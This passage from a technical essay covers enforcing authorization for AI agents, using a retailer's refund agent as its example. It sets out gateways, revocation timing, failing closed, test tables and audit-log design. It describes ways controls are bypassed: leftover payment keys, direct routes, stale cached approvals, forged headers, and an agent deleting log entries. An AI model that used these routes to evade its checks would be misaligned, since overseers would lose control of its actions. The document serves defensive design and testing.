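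Fenoglio and Treleaven's design avoids the assumption because the organizations don't share a domain. Each organization checks signed tokens against locally stored keys, so an outage at a partner's policy service can't stop the check and a partner's administrator can't change the result. However, tokens are hard to withdraw. The prototype supports expiry and key changes but can't immediately cancel a single valid token.

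### Three assumptions behind one guarantee

*Sovereign Execution Broker* contains the most explicit account of what a guarantee takes from its surroundings. Its broker stands between agents and cloud services, and a separate admission service issues a signed certificate for each approved change. The paper's theorem is that an agent can't change production systems unless the change matches a certificate that is valid, unexpired, unrevoked and unused. The target's current state must also still be close enough to what the admission service saw. The theorem rests on three assumptions about the deployment, each of which has an equivalent at the retailer:

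| Assumption | At the retailer | How it could break |
|---|---|---|
| No agent or wrapper holds standing credentials that can change production | The refund agent has no payment key | A developer leaves an old key in the agent's settings |
| Target systems accept changes only from the broker and the short sessions it issues | The payment service refuses everyone but the gateway's side | The accounting team gets direct access for monthly corrections |
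| Emergency accounts stay outside the agents' path, with their own authentication, authorization and audit | The finance manager's emergency login is on no machine that an agent uses | An engineer saves that login in a shared script |

The proof needs only a few lines to deal with a direct call from an agent, because the assumptions require the target to refuse it. The theorem therefore assumes that a deployment has no bypass path, and the operator has to establish that by testing.

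The paper's design also requires trust in the broker, its signing key, its database, the service that announces revocations and the cloud provider's access rules. It treats local administrators as untrusted. These assumptions are hard to combine, because whoever administers the access rules could let in a caller other than the broker. The design partly solves this by placing prohibitions in organization-wide policies, which the administrator of a single cloud account can't lift. The retailer could apply the same idea by giving one team control of the refund tool and another control of the list of callers it accepts.

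### When two checks fail together

Suppose an attacker has to defeat two checks, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If the checks fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If they share a host and can only be compromised through it, the chance is about 1%, and the second check adds almost no protection.

Most real arrangements are in between. Let s be the chance that the shared host is compromised, and q the chance that one check fails for reasons of its own while the host is sound. Then

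P(both fail) = s + (1 − s)q²

If each check keeps its total risk of 1%, the result depends on how much of that risk comes from the host:

| Share of the 1% that comes from the host | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One tenth | 0.11% |
| Half | 0.50% |
| All | 1.00% |

Even when the host accounts for only a tenth of the risk, a double failure is about eleven times as likely as it would be if the checks failed independently. These figures are all invented, and no operator knows the host's share of its own risk, s, precisely. But a small shared cause clearly matters more than any improvement to the individual checks.

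The shared cause can also be a model or a dataset. Sharma and Shah point out that two providers in the same region may depend on the same model and the same data. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues gave two language models 24 sets of router readings, each with one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Both models accepted all 24. A simple program rejected all 24, but it had the advantage of rules written for the four kinds of defect in the test. The 24 sets came from only six tasks and both models came from OpenAI, so the test can't show how often models from different developers fail together. The result is still a good reason not to count a second model as an independent check without evidence that it is one.

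The calculation also assumes that the two components check the same thing, which the gateway and the policy decision point do not. The gateway carries out whatever the policy decision point decides, so an attacker who controls either one can get a refund approved. If each has an independent 1% risk of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If all the risk comes from one shared host, the chance is 1%. Moving the two onto separate machines would therefore nearly double the chance that an attacker can get a refund approved.

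Separation helps here only if it limits what an attacker can do with each compromised component, or if another component repeats the important checks. For example, if the refund tool looked up the order's balance itself, it wouldn't pay a $900 refund on a $120 order, even if a compromised policy decision point had approved it.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes two enforcement points that should fail independently: the harness that handles the agent's tool calls and the network that carries its traffic. A request that exploits a bug in the harness still has to get past the network's rules, and a mistake in the network settings doesn't grant access to a tool. However, both receive the task's rules and current restrictions from the same control plane (the system that distributes them), so a wrong rule would reach both at once. Silverlock acknowledges this and requires the control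 plane to fail closed. The design comes with no measurements, and Cloudflare, which published it, sells network controls of this kind. The two points are still a good choice, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

### How long withdrawn authority lasts

When components keep their own copies of a decision, they can continue to allow requests after the permission has been withdrawn. Suppose the retailer stopped issuing one token per refund and let the agent reuse a token until it expired. The gateway doesn't check whether a token has been revoked. It allows 30 seconds for clock differences and caches each approval for 60 seconds, even if the token expires in that time.

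| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The identity provider issues a 300-second token, and a moment later the retailer shuts the agent's account |
| 10:05:00 | The token expires |
| 10:05:30 | The clock tolerance ends, and the gateway caches one last "yes" |
| 10:06:30 | The cached decision expires |

The agent has had unintended authority for up to 390 seconds. At two $120 refunds a second, an attacker could obtain 780 refunds, or $93,600, if they can find enough eligible orders and the cached answer covers them all. A limit of three calls per token, counted across all copies of the gateway, would reduce the loss to $360.

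The easiest repair is to make a cached decision expire no later than the token it came from, but this alone only reduces the window to 330 seconds and the loss to $79,200. Checking for revocation reduces both much further. *Sovereign Execution Broker* does this with a single counter. Every certificate records the counter's value when issued, and the broker rejects the certificate if the value has since changed. Each copy of the broker fetches the current value every five seconds. In tests, the delay between a revocation and complete rejection averaged 2.6 seconds, with a maximum of 5.2. At the same rate of refunds, 5.2 seconds allows about ten refunds, or $1,200.

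The five-second revocation figure covers only requests still waiting for the broker. Once the broker has issued a credential for the target system, that credential works until it expires. This takes 60 seconds on Kubernetes (a system for running containers) and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud service AWS, the shortest session AWS allows. In the paper's design, narrow permissions and a proxy are meant to limit misuse until then. The time needed to cut off access completely therefore also depends on how long the last credential in the chain lasts.

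The counter also can't target a single agent. Raising it because of one bad agent invalidates every certificate still waiting, so all the other agents have to apply again. That is acceptable in an emergency, but the retailer wouldn't want it each time an employee changed jobs.

Silverlock has a stricter procedure for tasks that are about to receive sensitive data. The system first removes some of the task's permissions, such as sending messages outside the company. The harness then holds the data back until every enforcement component has stopped using the old permissions, cleared its cached decisions and confirmed the new state. The agent therefore never has both the data and the old permissions, but one slow component can stop the whole task.

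Disagreeing clocks also make logs harder to interpret. Sharma and Shah treat a timestamp as an interval, the recorded time plus or minus the clock's possible error. If two clocks may each be off by 30 seconds, and the log shows a refund at 10:05:10 and the agent's shutdown at 10:05:20, the times don't show which came first. The gateway should record the version of the policy and the revocation data behind each decision, so that an investigator can see whether that data included the shutdown when the gateway issued the refund.

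### Library, sidecar, gateway or remote service

Builders usually choose among four places for a check. A library runs inside the program it checks. A sidecar is a separate program on the same host that handles the checked program's traffic. A gateway stands in front of the tool and serves many callers. A remote decision service returns decisions over the network but leaves the caller to enforce them. The delays in the table are medians from *Sovereign Execution Broker*, which reports 5,000 trials per configuration with one request at a time.

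| Placement | Measured delay | How a request gets around it | If it stops | What fails with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | About 0.3 ms to verify a certificate and match it to the request | Other code in the process skips the call | The program has usually stopped too | The program it checks |
| Sidecar | No figure in these designs | The program opens its own connection, unless the host prevents it | One copy of the program loses access | Everything on that host |
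| Gateway | 28.2 ms on Kubernetes and 136.9 ms on AWS for the full broker | A caller finds a second route or a leaked credential | Every caller loses access | All the tools behind it |
| Remote decision service | 2.4 ms for an uncached lookup of the current policy and revocation versions, 0.03 ms with a cache | The enforcement point doesn't ask, or ignores the answer | Enforcement points refuse, or use old answers | Every enforcement point that depends on it |

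Each row measures a different amount of work, so the delays can't be ranked against each other. On AWS, 132 of the broker's 136.9 milliseconds went to two calls to AWS, one to look up the target's current state and one to obtain a short-lived credential. A library that made the same two calls would be nearly as slow. (The paper's text gives 105.2 milliseconds for obtaining the credential and its tables give 46.7, but only the smaller figure fits the total.) A simpler proxy that compared requests with fixed rules added 8.2 to 8.5 milliseconds. For a refund that already waits seconds for a language model, these delays shouldn't determine whether the components are placed together or apart.

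Capacity might affect whether the enforcement components should be placed together or apart. The broker handled up to 820 requests a second on Kubernetes but only 240 on AWS, where Amazon began to refuse requests for new credentials. A gateway that obtains a new credential for every action can't process actions faster than the issuing service supplies credentials.

Whether a check can be bypassed is the better basis for deciding where to put it. A library or sidecar next to the refund agent can be bypassed, like AgentCap's wrapper, because it would run on the orchestration company's machines. The retailer's own check therefore belongs in the gateway. The policy decision point can run on the same host, since the gateway enforces its decisions anyway and a local call is faster and fails less often than a remote one. A company with fifty gateways might prefer one remote service so that all of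 them apply the same rules, and accept that they will all stop if that service fails.

### Signing messages between components

If the policy decision point is on another machine, the gateway has to verify that an approval is genuine and belongs to the current request. Mutual TLS proves which machine is at the other end of the connection. A signature on the decision can also be verified after the decision has passed through other programs, so the refund tool can check it directly instead of relying on the gateway.

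The signed answer should contain the decision, a hash of the exact request, the policy version, an expiry time and a single-use ID. The policy decision point should sign it with a private key that no other component has. If the components share one secret instead, any component that can check an answer can also forge one. Neither arrangement helps if the policy decision point is compromised, because its wrong answers will still have valid signatures.

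Verifying a signature took only 0.08 milliseconds in the broker's tests. Recording the one-time ID took longer, 3.2 milliseconds, because all copies of the broker have to consult the same database. For most companies, managing the keys is probably a bigger burden than these delays. Someone has to store the keys safely, replace them on schedule and notice before a certificate expires, because an expired certificate would stop refunds. Fenoglio and Treleaven keep the signing keys on an ordinary disk in their prototype and note that a production system would need hardware-backed storage.

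### The price of failing closed

When the gateway can't reach the policy decision point, it has to refuse the refund. Sharma and Shah apply this rule throughout their architecture, so an unavailable control service never counts as permission. *Sovereign Execution Broker* allows a short delay before refusing. In a simulated loss of connection to the revocation service, the broker kept using its cached value for up to five seconds and then rejected every request.

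Separating the components increases downtime. Suppose a refund needs the gateway, the policy decision point, the revocation service and the database, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are up about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). That means roughly 35 hours a year without refunds, compared with about 9 if the four share one host and fail only when it does. Extra copies of a component help only if they don't share a dependency. The broker's tests, for example, used three copies of the broker that all relied on one database service.

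Refusing new requests doesn't settle those that are halfway through. If the gateway crashes just after it has called the payment service, its records won't show on restart whether the customer has the money. The broker's developers simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that came before the call to the target system, nothing changed there. In the other 25, the broker looked up the outcome on the target, using an ID it had sent with the original call, and recorded every outcome correctly without repeating any change. Where a target offers no such lookup, the broker treats the certificate as used and the agent has to apply for a new one. The retailer should check that its payment provider accepts such an ID before relying on automatic recovery.

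Failing closed also lets an attacker stop all refunds by overloading any one of the four services. This is tolerable for refunds because customers can wait an hour and a manager can use the emergency account for urgent cases. It would be much harder to accept for a hospital system that orders medicine, where a delay can do more harm than a wrong approval. The operator of such a system should decide in advance which few actions may continue without a fresh decision, and for how long.

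### What hardware attestation adds

Everything above assumes that the machines run the software the operator installed. Hardware attestation provides evidence that they do. A security chip or the processor computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a protected key that traces back to the manufacturer. The retailer's key service can compare this hash with the approved version's hash before releasing the payment key to the gateway. Some processors can also run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't normally read.

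This is stronger than the workload attestation behind the refund agent's certificate, which relies on the host's operating system to describe the program accurately. With an enclave, the gateway can share a host with another program without having to trust the host's administrator. The enclave therefore removes part of the shared risk in the earlier calculation, but not the risk that the whole machine fails.

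The protection has drawbacks. Each software update changes the hash, so somebody has to approve the new value before the gateway can restart, even during an emergency repair at night. The retailer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. If the refund limit is set incorrectly, the enclave will still apply it.

It is unclear how much time an enclave would add to each refund. *Sovereign Execution Broker* mentions enclaves as one way to protect the broker, but the delays it reports are for a broker running on standard cloud machines in a private network. Fenoglio and Treleaven intend to keep signing keys in protected hardware but only simulated that storage. For refunds of up to $200, the retailer would probably do better to spend the money first on removing spare payment keys and closing direct routes to the refund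 tool. Hardware attestation makes more sense for the component that holds the keys for every payment, or when another company administers the machines.

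## Testing whether the boundary holds

A spare payment key or a forgotten route to the refund tool won't appear in the retailer's design documents, so somebody has to look for it. Most tests can run on a copy of the system that uses the payment provider's test mode. The search for bypass routes also has to cover the live system, because a copy has its own keys and network settings. To test a route there, the retailer can try to refund $1 on an order it placed with itself.

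### The procedure

1. List every path to each protected tool. The tester should start at the payment service and work outward, since the service's own list of accepted credentials may include keys that the builders forgot. The list should also cover network routes, emergency accounts and any other tool with the same effect. If cancelling an order automatically returns the money, the cancellation tool is a refund tool too.
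2. Try each path without the enforcement point. From the agent's machine, the tester calls the refund tool and the payment service directly, using every key that the search found. This tests the assumptions behind the theorem in *Sovereign Execution Broker*. The tester should also stop the gateway during a quiet hour and watch the payment provider's records, because any refund that still goes out must have used another path.
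3. Send requests with one invalid property at a time. The tester starts from a request that the stack accepts, changes one thing, and writes down beforehand which component should refuse it and why.
4. Disable each enforcement component. The tester stops the identity provider, the policy decision point, the revocation service, the order database and the audit store in turn, and sends a valid refund each time. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a similar test, a rerun with the component that witnesses each decision switched off. It is worth repeating the exercise with a service that answers very slowly or returns nonsense, since programs often handle that worse than a clean outage.
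5. Compare the recorded decision with what happened. If the audit store contains a refusal, the payment provider should have no payment.

*ResidualAuth* (2026) illustrates why the last step is needed. A model made eight unauthorized attempts in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect when the authorization decision was only advisory, and none did when a gate enforced it. The two sets would have looked the same in a log that recorded only attempts.

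### Changing only one thing

When a test request has two faults, one check can block it even if the check for the other fault is broken. In the tests in *Who May Release, Who Must Repair* (2026), the system held all 672 requests that had a forbidden route or purpose. But 504 of them also had a mismatched version or a revoked permission, which would have blocked them anyway. Only the other 168 tested the rule on routes and purposes by itself.

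The refund stack has the same problem. To test the audience check, the tester needs a token that the identity provider issued for the shipping service, along with a fresh proof of key possession. If the tester instead edits the audience in a refund token, the signature no longer matches, and the gateway rejects the token before checking the audience.

One working limit can also mask a failure in another. A $900 refund on the $120 order exceeds the order's balance, the agent's limit and Alice's limit, so a refusal shows only that at least one of those rules works. A $150 refund on the $120 order tests only the balance rule, and a $300 refund on a $300 order tests only the agent's limit. Alice's limit has no effect while the agent's is lower, so to test it the retailer has to register a temporary agent with a $1,000 limit and request $600 on a $600 order.

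The tester should count a refusal only if it happens for the expected reason. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) sets one expected stage and error code for each test and doesn't count a request that fails earlier for an unrelated reason. When a request can't avoid breaking several rules, the expected reason depends on the order of the checks. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (2026), an audit of the European digital identity wallet, therefore puts its 17 refusal rules in a fixed order and expects the first one that applies to be the reason for refusal.

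It also helps to turn a check off deliberately. If the gateway still refuses the wrong-audience token, some other rule is rejecting it. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) compares results with a check on and off for a gate that controls which software a robot may install. With its minimum-version check on, the gate stopped 966 of 1,000 attempts to install an outdated version. The other 34 got through because their version numbers contained stray spaces or suffixes that the check didn't normalize. With the check off, which was the default, the gate stopped none.

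### A test table for the refund

| Altered property | Expected result | Component that should refuse | Evidence it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: $120 on order 7731 | One payment of $120 | None | "Allow" and the provider's payment reference |
| None: $200 on a $200 order, exactly at the agent's limit | One payment of $200 | None | "Allow" and the provider's payment reference |
| None: a retry of the first request, with the same refund ID and a new token | The stored result, no second payment | None | A second entry that refers to the first payment |
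| Audience: a genuine token for the shipping service | Refuse | Gateway | "Wrong audience" and the token ID |
| Delegation: a genuine delegated token that expired at 09:45 | Refuse | Gateway | "Expired", the expiry time and the gateway's time |
| Amount: $150 on the $120 order | Refuse | Policy decision point | "Over order balance", the balance and the policy version |
| Purpose: "goodwill payment", which isn't on the list | Refuse | Policy decision point | "Unknown purpose" and the value received |
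| Internal header: no token, but a forged header that names Alice as verified | Refuse | Gateway | "No token" and a note that it removed the header |
| Decision service: a valid request while the policy decision point is off | Refuse | Gateway | "No decision" and the time of the failed query |
| Route: a direct call to the refund tool from the agent's machine | Refuse | Refund tool | An entry in the tool's own log with the sender's address |

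For every refusal, the tester also confirms with the payment provider that no money moved. The header test leaves out the token because, with a fully valid request, Alice would get her refund whether the gateway removed the forged header or trusted it. After the outage test, the tester restarts the policy decision point and sends the valid request again to confirm that refunds resume.

The first three rows matter as much as the others, since a gateway that blocked every request would pass every negative test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations don't report how often a defense blocks legitimate work. It says a defense that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behavior.

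Wrong refusals can waste many turns because agents may keep trying. *Agent Mesh* (2026) records twelve cases in which an enforcement layer rejected correct work. In the worst one, a faulty rule kept an agent from reading the file that contained the error it had to fix, and the agent used 107 turns without one accepted change.

Some of the valid test requests should be close to the limits of what is permitted. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no false rejections in 1,000 simulated trials, but attributes this to permitted and forbidden actions being easy to tell apart in the simulation. It predicts some false rejections in real use.

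### Evidence from another organization

The retailer's tester can inspect the retailer's own components but can't see how the orchestration company produced its records. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) proposes a reference model for the evidence that one organization needs before relying on an action by another's agent. A fixed manifest names the task, the parties, the action and the organization that will rely on the evidence. Each party then adds signed statements about the authority it gave, the decision it made or the effect it observed. No party may overwrite another's statement, so if the orchestration company records a blocked refund and the retailer records a payment, both statements stay in the file.

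The proposed test for such a system has four gates. A system that fails any one of them cannot pass overall, regardless of its other scores.

| Gate | What it examines | When the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The caller, the delegation and its limits | It accepts authority that is missing, revoked, out of scope or meant for another audience |
| Runtime decision | A decision under a named policy version, linked to what the enforcement point did | No decision is linked to enforcement, it accepts a substituted policy, or a forbidden action goes ahead |
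| Independent consumption | Whether an outside party can reach the expected verdict from the evidence it may see | The outside party needs private data from the tested system, treats evidence with missing links as complete, or reaches a different verdict |
| Failure handling | Revoked, outdated, conflicting, leaked or unavailable evidence | It silently accepts such evidence or reports an open dispute as settled |

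The outside party can return four verdicts: verified, rejected, uncertain, or escalated to whoever settles disputes. An "uncertain" verdict on a legitimate refund doesn't count as a false rejection, but it fails the third gate if the expected verdict was "verified". Without that rule, a checker could avoid errors by answering "uncertain" every time.

The tester must fix the expected answers before the run and can't base them only on the tested system's output. They can come from a list of who may do what, or from the balance of a test account. If they came only from the system's own records, a false report signed by a compromised agent would count as correct. Fixing the answers early also prevents the tester from adjusting the pass mark to the results. The mean of Leong's deletion rates, for example, rose from 1.21% to 12.9% under a rule chosen afterwards. If nobody can establish the truth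 of a disputed point, the tester marks it as unresolved but still specifies in advance which verdict the outside party should return.

Li and Xia present a design and three worked scenarios but no prototype or measurements, so their model is untested on real systems. Part of their approach does exist in working software. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) keeps the true outcome of each run outside the records that its verifier reads, and pairs each faulty record with a valid one.

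### What 750 clean trials prove

Suppose the retailer sends 750 bad requests and the stack refuses all of them. If each has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)⁷⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/750) ≈ 0.4%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the general result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that a bound of 1% takes 299 clean trials. For a bound of 0.01%, the retailer would need about 30,000. Even 0.4% isn't reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat, because at that rate somebody who made 1,000 similar attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

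The bound applies only to attempts drawn the same way as the test requests. An adaptive attacker studies the refusals, changes the request until one works, then sends it again. That request could succeed every time, even though it would almost never appear in a random sample. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) reports no missed faults and no false alarms in 27,000 runs, some clean and some with injected faults. When adversaries generated the messages, its full system caught 80.2% of the malicious ones. These were different tests, so the drop can't be measured precisely, but the first result would have been a poor predictor of the second.

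The bound means even less for deterministic checks. A program that compares two names gives the same answer every time, so testing 750 copies of one wrong-audience token is the same as testing it once. Using 750 different tokens adds little if each is wrong in a way the code was written to catch, as with the 750 records that Leong's signature check rejected. The retailer learns more by counting the rules and edge cases its tests cover. Edge cases for the amount include one cent over the limit, a negative number, a repeated field and 120 in another currency. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) includes currency, malformed input and safe counterexamples in its tests, which did not exchange messages with a live payment provider.

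A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a larger sample. In Kaur's invented example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a sound one. If a weak system fails on one in 1,000 prompts from a fixed list and a sound one fails on one in 2,000, a single failed attack is as much evidence of soundness as about 4,400 prompts without a failure. The retailer should therefore pay someone who knows the design to attack it, and not just run the same list for longer.

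### What the logs must contain

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a refund from the audit store without asking the agent what happened. For Alice's refund, the entries might look like this:

```
4181  10:03:07  decision
      alice > orchestration-layer > refund-agent
      refund $120, order 7731, ticket 2209
      purpose: damaged-order refund
      request hash 5e0c, policy 52, rule 14: allow
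4182  10:03:09  effect of 4181
      paid $120, request hash 5e0c, provider ref 9QX2
```

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires most of this, including the full delegation chain, the policy clauses behind the decision, and identifiers that link related records. Nobody may edit an entry, so a correction has to be a new entry that refers to the old one.

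*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) further divides the record into the decision, the instruction sent to the tool, the tool's report of what it did, and the observed effect. An approved call may never reach the tool, and the tool may report success even though the customer hasn't received the money. Comparing hashes of the authorized and executed actions can reveal a change between the check and the payment. If either record is missing, Abak's software reports the gap instead of passing the comparison.

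The order in which records are written also matters. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a broker records its authorization before an operation runs and the result afterwards. The operation doesn't run if the first write fails, but if the second fails, the broker can report the problem but can't undo the operation. At the retailer, someone who found an approval with no recorded result would look up the refund at the payment provider.

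The caller must not be able to write to the audit store, because an agent with write access could delete the record of its own refund or add an approval that nobody gave. The caller's text will still reach the log, for example in the reason for a refund, so the gateway should store that text in a separate field. Otherwise, ticket text with a line break and an invented "allow" could look like a real entry.

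Many designs also put a hash of the previous entry into each new one, so a change in the middle breaks the chain. These hashes don't detect the removal of entries from the end, because the shorter chain is still valid. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested this on a log of 600 entries, with a separately stored checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint detected a cut back to entry 350 but not one back to entry 550. The retailer should therefore send the latest hash every minute or so to a machine with different administrators.

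### Signed records can be false

As *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* points out, signatures identify the issuer and reveal later changes, but they can't show that the issuer told the truth. Anyone with the signing key can sign a record of a payment that never happened or leave out a real one.

Zhou shows that signed records can also mislead when nobody is lying. CATP issues signed receipts for an agent's actions, each of which refers to a log entry. Zhou made receipts with valid signatures that contradicted their own evidence, and the software accepted five of them because it did not compare all the copied fields. It rejected all five after Zhou added the comparisons. Another fault remained. The software joined a command's arguments with spaces before hashing them, so "delete" followed by the single name "old file" produced the same record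 as "delete" followed by two names, "old" and "file". A valid receipt therefore couldn't show which command the agent had requested.

An independent checker can find some of these errors. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses a separate program that reconstructs each decision from the records without using the original code. The checker can expose a bug in the policy engine, but a false order balance would lead both programs to the same wrong answer. To catch a false balance, the retailer needs a source that its own stack doesn't control, such as the payment provider's statement.

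Matching records with the orchestration company is harder. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that when one company's agent delegates to another's, both companies need consistent records that refer to each other, and that no single standard is widely used yet. The contract should at least require both companies to log the same ID for each request.

### Signs of a failing boundary

Tests cover the day on which they run. Between tests, the following signs deserve attention:

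| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A payment without a matching decision | A bypass route or a leaked key | Ask the provider which credential made the payment, and revoke it |
| Several agents using one identity | A copied credential or a shared registration | Give each agent its own identity, and withdraw the shared one |
| Refunds continuing while the policy decision point is down | The gateway fails open or uses old approvals | Stop refunds, and check how long approvals stay in the cache |
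| Refusals dropping to zero after an update | Someone switched off a check, or traffic takes another route | Repeat the negative tests |
| One agent repeating the same refused request | A rule blocks legitimate work, or somebody is probing it | Have a person read the request |
| Missing entry numbers | Lost or deleted records | Compare the log with the hashes stored elsewhere |
| Weekly use of the emergency account | Staff use it to avoid the normal checks | Find out which legitimate task the checks are blocking |

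Agents that share an identity cause the same problems as an agent that signs in as Alice. The log doesn't make clear who acted, and the retailer can't block one without blocking the others.

Payments with no matching decision are the most serious sign, and the gateway's log can't reveal them. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) warns that an agent with direct credentials can bypass the controls without appearing in the ledger. Each night, the retailer can match the provider's list of refunds against the audit store. A refund near midnight may appear a day late on one side, but any other unmatched payment, even one for only $120, needs an explanation the next morning because whoever made it may still have the key.
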